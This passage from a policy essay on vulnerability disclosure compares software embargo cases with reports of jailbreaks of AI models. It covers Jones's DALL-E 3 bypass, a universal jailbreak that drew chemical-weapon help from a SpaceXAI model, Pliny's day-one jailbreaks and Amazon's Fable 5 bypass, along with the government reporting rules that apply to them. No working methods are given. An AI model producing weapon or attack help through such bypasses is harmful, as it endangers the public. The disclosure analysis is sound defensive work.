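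Lynn defied both companies, but a fix had already been available for about three months. Cisco should have warned customers in April, but the warning didn't come until July. Cisco had reason to worry about the talk, since customers update routers slowly and Lynn's method could work with flaws other than the one it had fixed. It could have raised this when it first learned about the talk. By the time its staff were cutting up the conference books, its efforts mostly drew attention to the talk.

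Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a similar experience in 2008. They found weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's transit authority and intended to present them on 10 August at DEF CON, another Las Vegas conference. The authority heard about the talk in late July, and its representatives met the students on 4 August. The students thought the meeting had settled the matter, since they planned to leave out key details. On 8 August the authority sued them, and the next day a federal judge barred them from giving the talk.

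The conference had already handed out the students' slides. Worse, the authority attached their confidential report to its public court filings, and the report contained more detail than the talk would have. On 19 August a second judge let the order lapse, finding that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably did not cover speaking to an audience. The two sides settled later that year, and the students agreed to help the authority improve its system.

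The students made the first mistake by giving the authority less than two weeks to deal with a problem in cards carried by passengers all over the city. Even 90 days would not have been enough to replace the cards, but earlier contact would have given the authority time to work out which details were dangerous, and a less hurried lawyer might have filed the report under seal.

### Embargoes that leaked

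Early in 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could use it to send people who typed their bank's address to a fake site. The weakness was in the design, so it affected products from many vendors. Kaminsky asked Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, to help gather the people who could fix it. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls that they were nervous about leaks. When Kaminsky first described the flaw to the DNS specialist Paul Vixie by telephone, Vixie told him never to mention it on an unencrypted line again.

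The vendors released their patches together on 8 July, and it took some skill to work out the flaw from them. Kaminsky planned to explain it at Black Hat in August and asked other researchers not to speculate until people had installed the patches. Some of them doubted that he had found anything new, so he briefed a few sceptics privately, including one at the security firm Matasano. On 21 July another researcher published a guess that was close to the truth. Matasano then accidentally posted the explanation it had prepared for later release.

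Exploit code appeared within days. According to Bitdefender's *On The Cost of 5 Minutes Of Fame*, a second version came out two days after the first, while many servers were still vulnerable.

The people building the patches had kept the details secret for months. The leak came from a firm that wasn't involved in the patching and knew the details only because Kaminsky wanted someone respected to vouch for him. Still, the published guess suggests that the details would not have stayed secret until August anyway. The embargo gave every vendor time to finish a patch and users 13 days to install it, so it was at least a partial success.

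The embargo on the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws lasted much longer. On 1 June 2017, Jann Horn of Project Zero reported to Intel, AMD and Arm that a malicious program could read data it should not see by exploiting the way processors work ahead. Several other teams independently found the same flaws while the companies worked on fixes. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

Linux, one of the operating systems that needed changes, is developed in public. In late December anyone could watch its developers rush through a large change that slowed computers down, with little explanation of why the slowdown was justified. An AMD engineer then explained on a public mailing list why AMD's chips did not need the change, and from this knowledgeable readers could infer roughly what the flaw was. The Register ran the story on 2 January. Other researchers began to reconstruct the attack,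 and the companies published on 3 January, six days early.

Some smaller cloud companies and makers of operating systems had received little or no notice. CERT/CC, the coordinator most likely to get questions from the public, was also unprepared. Its first advice was to replace the processor, which hardly anyone could do. Some fixes were still faulty after seven months. Later that January, Intel had to tell customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

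The failure in this case was in planning. The group included an open-source project, so it could not count on hiding a large fix until a chosen day, and it should have had advisories ready for the people it had left out. Fixes to a hosted AI model are easier to keep secret, because the developer can change a classifier without showing anyone the change.

### A finder who stopped cooperating

Some finders give up on coordination. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities in 2026. They present this as what happens when vendors go too far with legal threats or break promises made in good faith. They do not give Microsoft's side, so it is hard to say how much the company was to blame.

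Whoever was right, publishing a flaw in anger puts the vendor's customers at risk over a dispute they had no part in. A norm could have helped earlier, when the relationship was failing but the flaws were still private. A finder who no longer trusts a vendor can hand the case to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which will set a disclosure date regardless of the dispute. That works only if the finder trusts the coordinator more than the vendor, and someone who has received a lawyer's letter may not trust the coordinator either.

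### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on those servers. The disclosure involved more parties than any other case in this section, and several of them made mistakes in its last few days. The following dates come mainly from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) and from *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), which sets out the account of Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard.

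| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the more serious flaw, but work on a fix stalls |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif, a security firm auditing PHP in an OpenAI programme, reports a working attack, and OpenAI separately reports the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz, another security firm, reports further ways to attack |
| 16 October | One of the researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw itself that night |
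| 17 October | Chainguard gets the full details and helps to test the fixes |
| 20 October | A forum user reveals that the flaws exist, PHP brings its release forward by a day, and Calif posts a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes software with the fix built in |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The planned time for everyone else's release |

The delay began in 2024, when every available fix threatened to break existing software or create a new weakness, and nobody knew of a working attack. PHP's security team decided by consensus and could not agree which drawbacks to accept. The PHP Foundation, which pays several of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions. A deadline from an outside finder might have forced a choice, but there was none at that stage.

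Once Calif had shown a working attack, the PHP team needed 71 days to release a fix, which is within Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Volker Dusch, who worked on the response, described some of the work involved in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). PHP publishes only source code, so companies and projects such as Red Hat and Debian have to turn each fix into installable packages. The team also helped prepare fixes for versions it no longer supports, and gave firewall companies time to write rules that would protect unpatched sites.

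A board member of the foundation said close to 100 vendors were under the same embargo. They all had a reason to know, but each additional vendor made a leak more likely.

### How little a hint has to contain

On 16 October, Chainguard received a hint, apparently only that a PHP flaw was on the way. Lorenc says his company found the flaw that night with its own tools, a frontier AI model and a basic prompt. Moussouris concludes that giving a hint to skilled people amounts to disclosing the flaw.

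This case suggests that naming the affected product in an early notice, as Project Zero does, is no longer harmless when an AI model can search the whole program in an evening. One case does not refute the practice, especially since Chainguard is a specialist firm and a hint from a known researcher is more persuasive than a routine notice. For AI safeguards, disclosing that a bypass exists probably helps attackers less, since most already assume that one does. Disclosing the type of technique would help them more.

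The case also offers some evidence about rediscovery. Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, and Chainguard found it about two months later. The discoveries were not fully independent, because Calif was working in OpenAI's own programme and Chainguard knew where to look. Still, assuming that nobody else could find the flaw during those 71 days would have been unwise. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) states that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches came out. The attempt came three days before the public leak.

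The leak came from someone outside the group, and an embargo binds only the people who have agreed to it. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that a user of the Hacker News forum posted the flaws' CVE numbers, supposed severity and range of affected versions. The user was unaware of any restrictions on disclosure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

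Calif's video did more damage because it showed the attack working and revealed further details. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the video kept circulating after Calif deleted it. The PHP Foundation thought the video sped up others' attempts to write an exploit, though it found no working exploit before the release. Dusch later checked several supposed exploits from social media and found they worked only against specially modified software.

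### Did Chainguard have a good reason?

Chainguard had received the patch early on the understanding that it would wait. Lorenc said it did not wait because the flaw had been easy to find, much about the fixes was already public, and other security vendors had told the group that they were seeing exploits in use. Nils Adermann, the board member who wrote the foundation's statement, replied that those vendors had reported only probing and attempted exploits, and that nobody had confirmed a success. The two also disagree about whether Chainguard gave proper notice. Lorenc says he told the group immediately, while Adermann says there was no communication with the PHP team.

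Barnes sides with the foundation, arguing that embargoes would be meaningless if probing could end them, because someone is always probing. That is true of PHP servers in general, but if strangers were trying this particular flaw, the embargo was no longer keeping it from them, whether or not their attempts had worked yet.

Even so, Chainguard's decision looks poor. Anyone could use its builds for free, but most people get PHP elsewhere and had to wait for the fix while attackers could study it. The early release gave Chainguard's users the fix about six hours ahead of a date that PHP had already brought forward.

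Both sides accepted that evidence of attacks could justify an early release. PHP's maintainers had publicly reserved the right to release sooner if details got out or if attackers were using the flaws. But the group seems not to have agreed on how strong the evidence had to be or who would decide. Two sentences in the embargo terms could have settled this, for instance by requiring a confirmed attack and leaving the decision to PHP's security team.

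The damage was smaller than many people had feared. Operators took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote on 30 October that the expected wave of mass hacking had largely not happened. There were serious exceptions. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether defenders had overreacted. That is hard to judge, because a successful emergency response also looks like an overreaction afterwards. The harm done by the six hours is just as uncertain, since attackers could study the official patch by that afternoon.

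### Reports that AI developers did not act on

The AI cases are simpler, and the failures came much earlier in the process. In early December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft also used in its own products. He reported it inside Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. He did, and says he heard nothing back. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model. He deleted the letter after Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

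In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely online, and reports linked some of them to a Microsoft image tool. On 30 January, Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general about the weakness and Microsoft's handling of it. OpenAI then said it had investigated his report promptly and that his technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft likewise said his techniques had not bypassed the filters in its products.

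The companies may have been right, because a model can produce a bad image without anyone having bypassed a filter. But if OpenAI had checked Jones's report in December, it could have told him so then. He would have had a technical answer to dispute, and perhaps no reason to write an open letter. Microsoft made things worse by treating the letter as a legal problem, much as Cisco had treated Lynn's talk. A finder who works for one of the companies involved is in an unusually weak position, because the lawyers asking for silence represent the finder's employer.

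Publicity seems to have had an effect. On 6 March Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board about violent and sexual images that Microsoft's tool produced from fairly ordinary requests. He said he had been raising such problems since December. Within days of the press coverage, Microsoft had blocked several of the terms he had used. But blocking a few words is a narrow fix, and his March complaint was mostly about the tool's everyday behaviour, not the reported bypass.

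Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to SpaceXAI got even less of a response, only the automated reply. The report described a universal bypass and included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. They included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon able to cause mass destruction. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the episode publicly without revealing the method.

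SpaceXAI might have read the report and fixed the problem without replying, but leaving the finder with no way to know is itself a failure. How little it took FAR.AI to break Grok 4.5 in July 2026 makes it less likely that the company was working through its reports, though it isn't evidence about this particular bypass. The process failed at the first step, in which someone reads a report and replies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, but most finders have no such contacts.

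The ten months of silence also show how a deadline could help both the finder and the public. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule, Barton-Cooper could have told the public in early December 2025 that SpaceXAI had not answered a report of a universal bypass, without revealing any of the method.

### Pliny the Liberator's change of approach

Some finders go public without trying to report privately first. A well-known jailbreaker who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator usually announces a bypass as soon as a model comes out. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a family of models that anyone can download, along with a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in them. Pliny announced a bypass on social media within about a day, in a post that mentioned drugs, a nerve agent and malware. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) contrasts this announcement with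 the private submission that OpenAI had invited.

A private report could not have fixed the copies people had already downloaded, but it could have given OpenAI a chance to improve the next release. The case for waiting to publish is much stronger with a hosted model.

In July 2026 Pliny announced a withholding period before publishing. It is unclear what came of it. Pliny had built a reputation on speed, so even one delay suggests that people who publish at once can change their habits. But a withholding period protects the public only if the developer learns enough about the failure to work on a fix in that time. A finder who announces a delay without sending a report alerts attackers that there is something to look for without telling the developer what to fix.

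### Who was at fault, and would a norm have helped?

The table lists the step that did the most damage in each case, though blame is easier to assign in some than in others. It omits Pliny's case because the outcome is unclear.

| Case | Step that failed | Who was mainly responsible | Would a clear norm have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn and Cisco, 2005 | Warning customers about the fix | Company | Probably |
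| MIT students, 2008 | Early contact, then keeping the report out of court filings | Finders and company | Probably |
| DNS flaw, 2008 | Limiting the details to people who needed them | Finder and a third party | Only partly |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | Preparing for an early leak | Companies | Partly |
| Six Microsoft flaws, 2026 | Settling a dispute before publication | Disputed | Perhaps |
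| PHP2Shell, 2026 | Keeping the secret, and agreeing on when to end the embargo | Third parties and one finder | The early release, yes; the leak, no |
| Jones, 2023–24 | Giving the finder a reasoned answer | Companies | Probably |
| Barton-Cooper, 2025 | Giving the finder any answer | Company | Yes, if the company followed it |

Norms look most promising where the missing step would have taken little time. A reply to Barton-Cooper would have taken SpaceXAI a few minutes, and a short explanation would have taken OpenAI perhaps an hour. ISO/IEC 29147 already has rules for acknowledging reports and keeping finders informed, but these failures happened because nothing obliged the companies to follow such rules for bypasses.

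Stricter warnings would do little to prevent accidental leaks like those by Matasano and Calif, who both knew about the embargo and had no wish to break it. It would help more to give the details to fewer people, and to have an advisory and an emergency fix ready from the first week in case they leak anyway.

The risk of a leak is lower for most bypasses of hosted models. If one developer can fix the problem alone, only the finder and a small team need to know about it, and there is no chain of distributors like the one behind PHP. The risk rises again when a bypass works on several companies' models.

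The table also contains few cases in which a finder published working details without telling anyone first. This may be partly because people are more likely to remember lawsuits and broken embargoes, where each side has its own account, than a published flaw that caused the vendor brief trouble.

### A disclosure that worked

All of these cases are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often disclosure fails. When a developer fixes a bypass within a week and thanks the person who reported it, the news rarely covers it, and some NDAs bar the finder from discussing it. Software security gives a better sense of how often disclosure works. Vendors fixed the vast majority of the flaws that Project Zero reported under its deadline, though few people outside the field could name any of them.

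One AI disclosure in 2023 roughly followed the software model. In July, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities discovered that they could get ChatGPT to abandon its trained behaviour and repeat passages from its training data, some of which included people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days before publishing on 28 November. Nobody went to court, and the paper explained the method in full so that other researchers could check it.

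The researchers who found this flaw had advantages that Barton-Cooper and Jones lacked. They belonged to prominent institutions, and OpenAI could expect them to publish a paper on a known date. The flaw was also less dangerous than a bypass that helps someone build a weapon, so publishing the details was easier to justify. The researchers warned that blocking their method would not remove the memorised text from the model, so another method might still extract it.

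## Should a finder tell governments, and when?

Shane Jones wrote to members of Congress only after contacting both Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon moved much faster in June 2026, telling the US government about a bypass of Claude Fable 5 two days after the model's release. By the next night, Anthropic had taken the model offline for everyone. No law required Amazon to report the bypass, and the government had no established procedure for judging how serious it was.

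A finder has no good reason to contact a government about most bypasses. For the few that could contribute to mass harm, an early report can be worth the risk, depending largely on who receives it and what the finder sends.

### From launch to shutdown

According to a source close to Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the company had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government did not object. The model came out that Tuesday alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a way to make it do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest account of the episode, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

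On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about another matter. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the bypass and that the officials encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He told Bessent the same day, and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's leading models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations.

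There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, which the caller did not explain.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. Anthropic had to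 work out for itself which report the officials were relying on.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique and CAISI had tested it. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

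### Was the bypass serious?

The day after the shutdown, David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon cannot be minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the bypass or paused access.

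Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few simple, already known flaws. Its later tests supported this. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted some. They relied on requests that defenders make every day, followed by several manual steps. She called the directive misguided and said that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic's new classifier did block the technique, but the company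 admitted that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is roughly the trade-off she had predicted.

The evidence that this bypass was minor is fairly good. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its tests, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them. Moussouris, who also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, reached the same view from the report. Sacks argued publicly mainly about what a bypass of Fable 5 could unlock in principle. That concern was reasonable, since UK AISI had extended a bypass of the same model to longer tasks within days, but it isn't evidence that Amazon's technique was dangerous.

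The bypass may not have been the only reason for the controls. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency, which collects foreign electronic intelligence, had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China. Semafor reported a separate suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the bypass. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the cause of the shutdown "hotly debated".

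If the government already wanted to restrict the model, Amazon's report gave it an opportunity to do so. A finder usually can't know about such disputes and so can't predict how officials will use a report.

The legal tool was also new to this kind of problem. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". These doubts would not have helped Anthropic that Friday, because the order took effect at once.

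### Why tell a government early?

A government can act on things that neither the finder nor the developer controls. If a bypass gets a model to give useful help with hacking, officials can warn the hospitals, banks or utilities that attackers are most likely to target. If the model helps with a biological weapon, officials can ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to watch for certain orders. Officials can take either step without publishing anything.

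Intelligence agencies may also know whether anyone is trying to misuse the model. For example, an agency might have seen a terrorist group discussing a bypass that the finder regards as a curiosity. A government that can test many developers' models can also check whether the bypass works on other models, which a finder with one account and a limited budget may be unable to do.

Governments can also check a developer's own assessment or press a developer that ignores reports. A message from a government would have been much harder for SpaceXAI to ignore than Barton-Cooper's email.

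The benefits of telling a government are smaller when the developer is competent and responsive. If the developer can block the technique within days and search its logs for earlier use, involving a government may do little except add another party that could leak the technique.

### What could go wrong?

The Fable 5 shutdown is the clearest example of a disproportionate response. It lasted almost three weeks and affected a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Defenders lost access along with everyone else. Lawfare reported that users abroad lost trust that would be difficult to rebuild, and several foreign companies began promoting their own models as safe from American export controls.

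Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases, since every developer's safeguards have narrow bypasses. It is right about the bypasses. If any one of them could justify withdrawing a model, every rival, and every finder with a contact in government, would have a chance of getting a product withdrawn. There is no evidence that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, wanted this outcome, but a norm also has to work for finders with worse motives.

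Finders may also become more reluctant to report. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about their company having "snitched" on Anthropic. A large company can ignore such jokes, but an academic who depends on a developer for access may decide that telling a government is too hostile.

The other dangers are that a government will leak the bypass or want to use it. Governments have handled secret software flaws for decades, and their record gives some idea of how likely each is.

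### China's two-day rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. The maker of a product must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules only encourage outside finders to report to the ministry. But they restrict what finders may publish before there is a fix, and they forbid giving undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

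Log4Shell showed how weak the distinction between makers and finders could be. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed ordinary coordinated disclosure by privately reporting the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected software. The flaw became public on 9 December. Later that month, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, because the company had not told it promptly. It is debatable whether the two-day duty applied, since Alibaba Cloud had found the flaw in someone else's software, but other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that it was safer to tell the ministry anyway.

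If Alibaba Cloud had reported within two days, the ministry would have known about Log4Shell 13 days before the public did. It could have used that time to protect Chinese networks or to pass the flaw to state hackers. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that reports submitted to the ministry reach bodies linked to China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to an increase in Chinese state hackers' use of zero-days. Its evidence rested largely on timing, so it doesn't prove that hackers used any particular report. Still, a finder should assume that an intelligence agency can read any report it is entitled to receive.

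It is unclear whether China would treat a bypass of an AI model's safeguards as a vulnerability in a network product. If it did, a researcher there could report the bypass to an American developer but might break the law by sending it to a foreign coordinator or evaluator.

### Europe's 24-hour warning

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports in fewer cases. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

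In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the reporting duty. They warned that many government bodies would have access to what amounted to a live list of unpatched flaws, that hackers would try to steal it, and that some governments might use the flaws for surveillance. They also feared that researchers would be less willing to tell a company about a flaw if the company had to tell the state. They wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attacks, and they wanted the reporting period to start only once there was some protection against the flaw.

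The final Act addresses some of these objections. The national team that receives a report can delay sharing it with other countries for security reasons, and a researcher's good-faith test does not count as exploitation. But a manufacturer must still report before it has a fix. The duty took effect less than three months ago, so it is too early to tell whether the experts were right about leaks.

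The Act places no duty on outside finders, although anyone may voluntarily report a flaw to the same bodies. It mostly excludes services that run entirely on a company's own computers, so a bypass of a hosted model would seldom trigger it. Finders could still use its threshold, active exploitation, to decide when to tell a government. Once attackers are using a flaw, keeping it secret protects less, and a quick warning can still help potential victims. Telling a government at that point is therefore less risky and more useful than telling it about a flaw nobody has exploited.

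### When a government prefers to keep the flaw

The US government finds and buys software flaws, and it keeps some for spying. Agencies decide which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, a board of several agencies weighs a flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the danger of leaving it unfixed. The NSA provides the secretariat. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, including ten it had considered in earlier years, but it did not say how many it kept.

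A flaw that a government keeps secret can leak. The NSA used one Windows flaw for more than five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit for it, known as EternalBlue. A month later the WannaCry worm used the exploit to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

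The Equities Process makes such decisions more orderly, but it offers little to outside finders, because the board deliberates in secret and they have no vote. The process also wasn't written with safeguard bypasses in mind.

The risk that a government will use a bypass offensively is probably lower than for a Windows flaw, at least if that government is on good terms with the developer. American agencies can ask a developer for a version with fewer safeguards, and using a bypass on a hosted model leaves a record on the developer's computers. Governments that cannot get such a version have much more to gain from a bypass.

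A bypassed model may also reveal a new flaw in someone else's software. That flaw is an ordinary zero-day and could be useful to any intelligence agency. The finder should report it separately to the software's vendor and leave it out of any report to a government about the bypass.

### Who must report what now

Legal duties to report AI incidents fall on developers. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, set out the deadlines.

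| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same kind of incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed its safety chapter | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
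| | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A bypass usually falls outside all of these rules until it causes harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Suppose an outsider reports a universal bypass that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, and nobody has misused it. The bypass fits none of the four categories, so the developer would not have to tell any of the three states.

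Arnold and Llerena argue that governments learn little from laws that require a report only after a disaster everyone has already noticed. They were writing about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the criticism applies here too. They would rather have developers send brief reports of anything that reveals a safety or security failure in a high-risk area, with heavier requirements for the worst incidents. Such a rule would cover serious bypasses and make it less important for finders to contact governments themselves.

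SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. The same definition of an incident applies, so a report of an unexploited bypass may be of little use to the office.

People who work for a developer have more protection than outsiders. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing California staff who manage risk if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The European AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers. Someone in Jones's position could now have better options than an open letter on LinkedIn, depending on where they lived and what their job was.

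Developers can voluntarily promise more than the law requires. On 30 June Anthropic promised to investigate significant bypasses quickly, notify the appropriate US officials and share its new safeguards with them for testing. Anyone who sends Anthropic a significant bypass should therefore expect the US government to hear about it. A finder who objects, perhaps because they live in a country with poor relations with the US, should ask Anthropic, before sending the details, what it will pass on.

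### The clearinghouse is for software

Ten days before the Fable 5 directive, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the NSA, CISA and others. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, verify them and help distribute patches. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not mention bypasses of AI models' safeguards.

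The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. They arrive through VINCE, the web platform CERT/CC uses for coordination. The law firm Steptoe says anyone can report through VINCE, anonymously if they wish, but *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a note from another law firm, McDonald Hopkins, says Gold Eagle is not available for public use. Both could be true if the public can submit reports to VINCE but only the government and its partners can use the system behind it.

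Experts interviewed in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought Gold Eagle could help remove duplicate reports and get fixes to everyone affected, but they doubted much of the rest. Moussouris said CERT/CC lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also repeated the main objection to the European rule, calling a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". The experts worried that the Treasury had neither the expertise nor the relationships with researchers that CERT/CC and CISA had built over many years.

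Moussouris was blunter on the website of her company, Luta Security, which compared a disclosure programme that cannot process its reports to "an organism without a digestive system". By November there was a further sign of confusion about who was in charge. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that a new White House task force on AI did not include CISA, and that experts expected the omission to make it harder for the group to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

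Gold Eagle is therefore a reasonable place to report an ordinary software flaw that needs national coordination, including one found by a model whose safeguards were bypassed, but it is a doubtful place to report the bypass itself. Steptoe says that VINCE eventually publishes reported flaws with suggested remedies. Publication helps users who can install a patch, but it could be harmful when the report contains text that gets a model to assist with an attack.

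The order also created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This could help officials find bypasses earlier, but the order gives outside finders no role. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that the Fable 5 controls have since made the framework voluntary "in name only".

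### A standing desk for bypasses

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for reported bypasses, which would be closer to what finders need. Staff would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it against other developers' models, judge its severity and share the result across the government. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

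Under the proposal, the government's response would depend on how severe the failure was. In the mildest cases, the developer would fix the specific bypass. More serious cases could lead to broader changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, in the most extreme cases, an end to public access. Had this process existed in June, CAISI could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before the Commerce Department sent its letter. Anthropic's results suggest that officials would have had a weak case for ending public access, though the process would not have stopped them from doing so.

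One weakness of the CNAS plan for finders is that it might require them to get permission to publish. It calls for the agencies to "authorize public disclosure" in a way that limits the risk. If that means requiring permission, the United States would be adopting one of the more troubling features of the Chinese system. Letting the agencies request a delay with a fixed end date would protect the public nearly as well.

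The other weakness is the NSA's role. The agency has excellent technical staff and knows what foreign hackers are doing, but it also exploits other people's security flaws, and many researchers will remember EternalBlue. CAISI would be a better recipient for reports. It could then ask the NSA for help when needed, ideally without passing on the working text.

It is unclear whether CAISI or the NSA has adopted any of this since June. Anthropic's promises partly overlap with this but apply only to Anthropic, and CAISI has shown, by testing the new classifier, that it can do part of the work. A finder with a bypass of another developer's model can't rely on Anthropic's promises or on CAISI doing similar tests.

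### When is it worth telling them?

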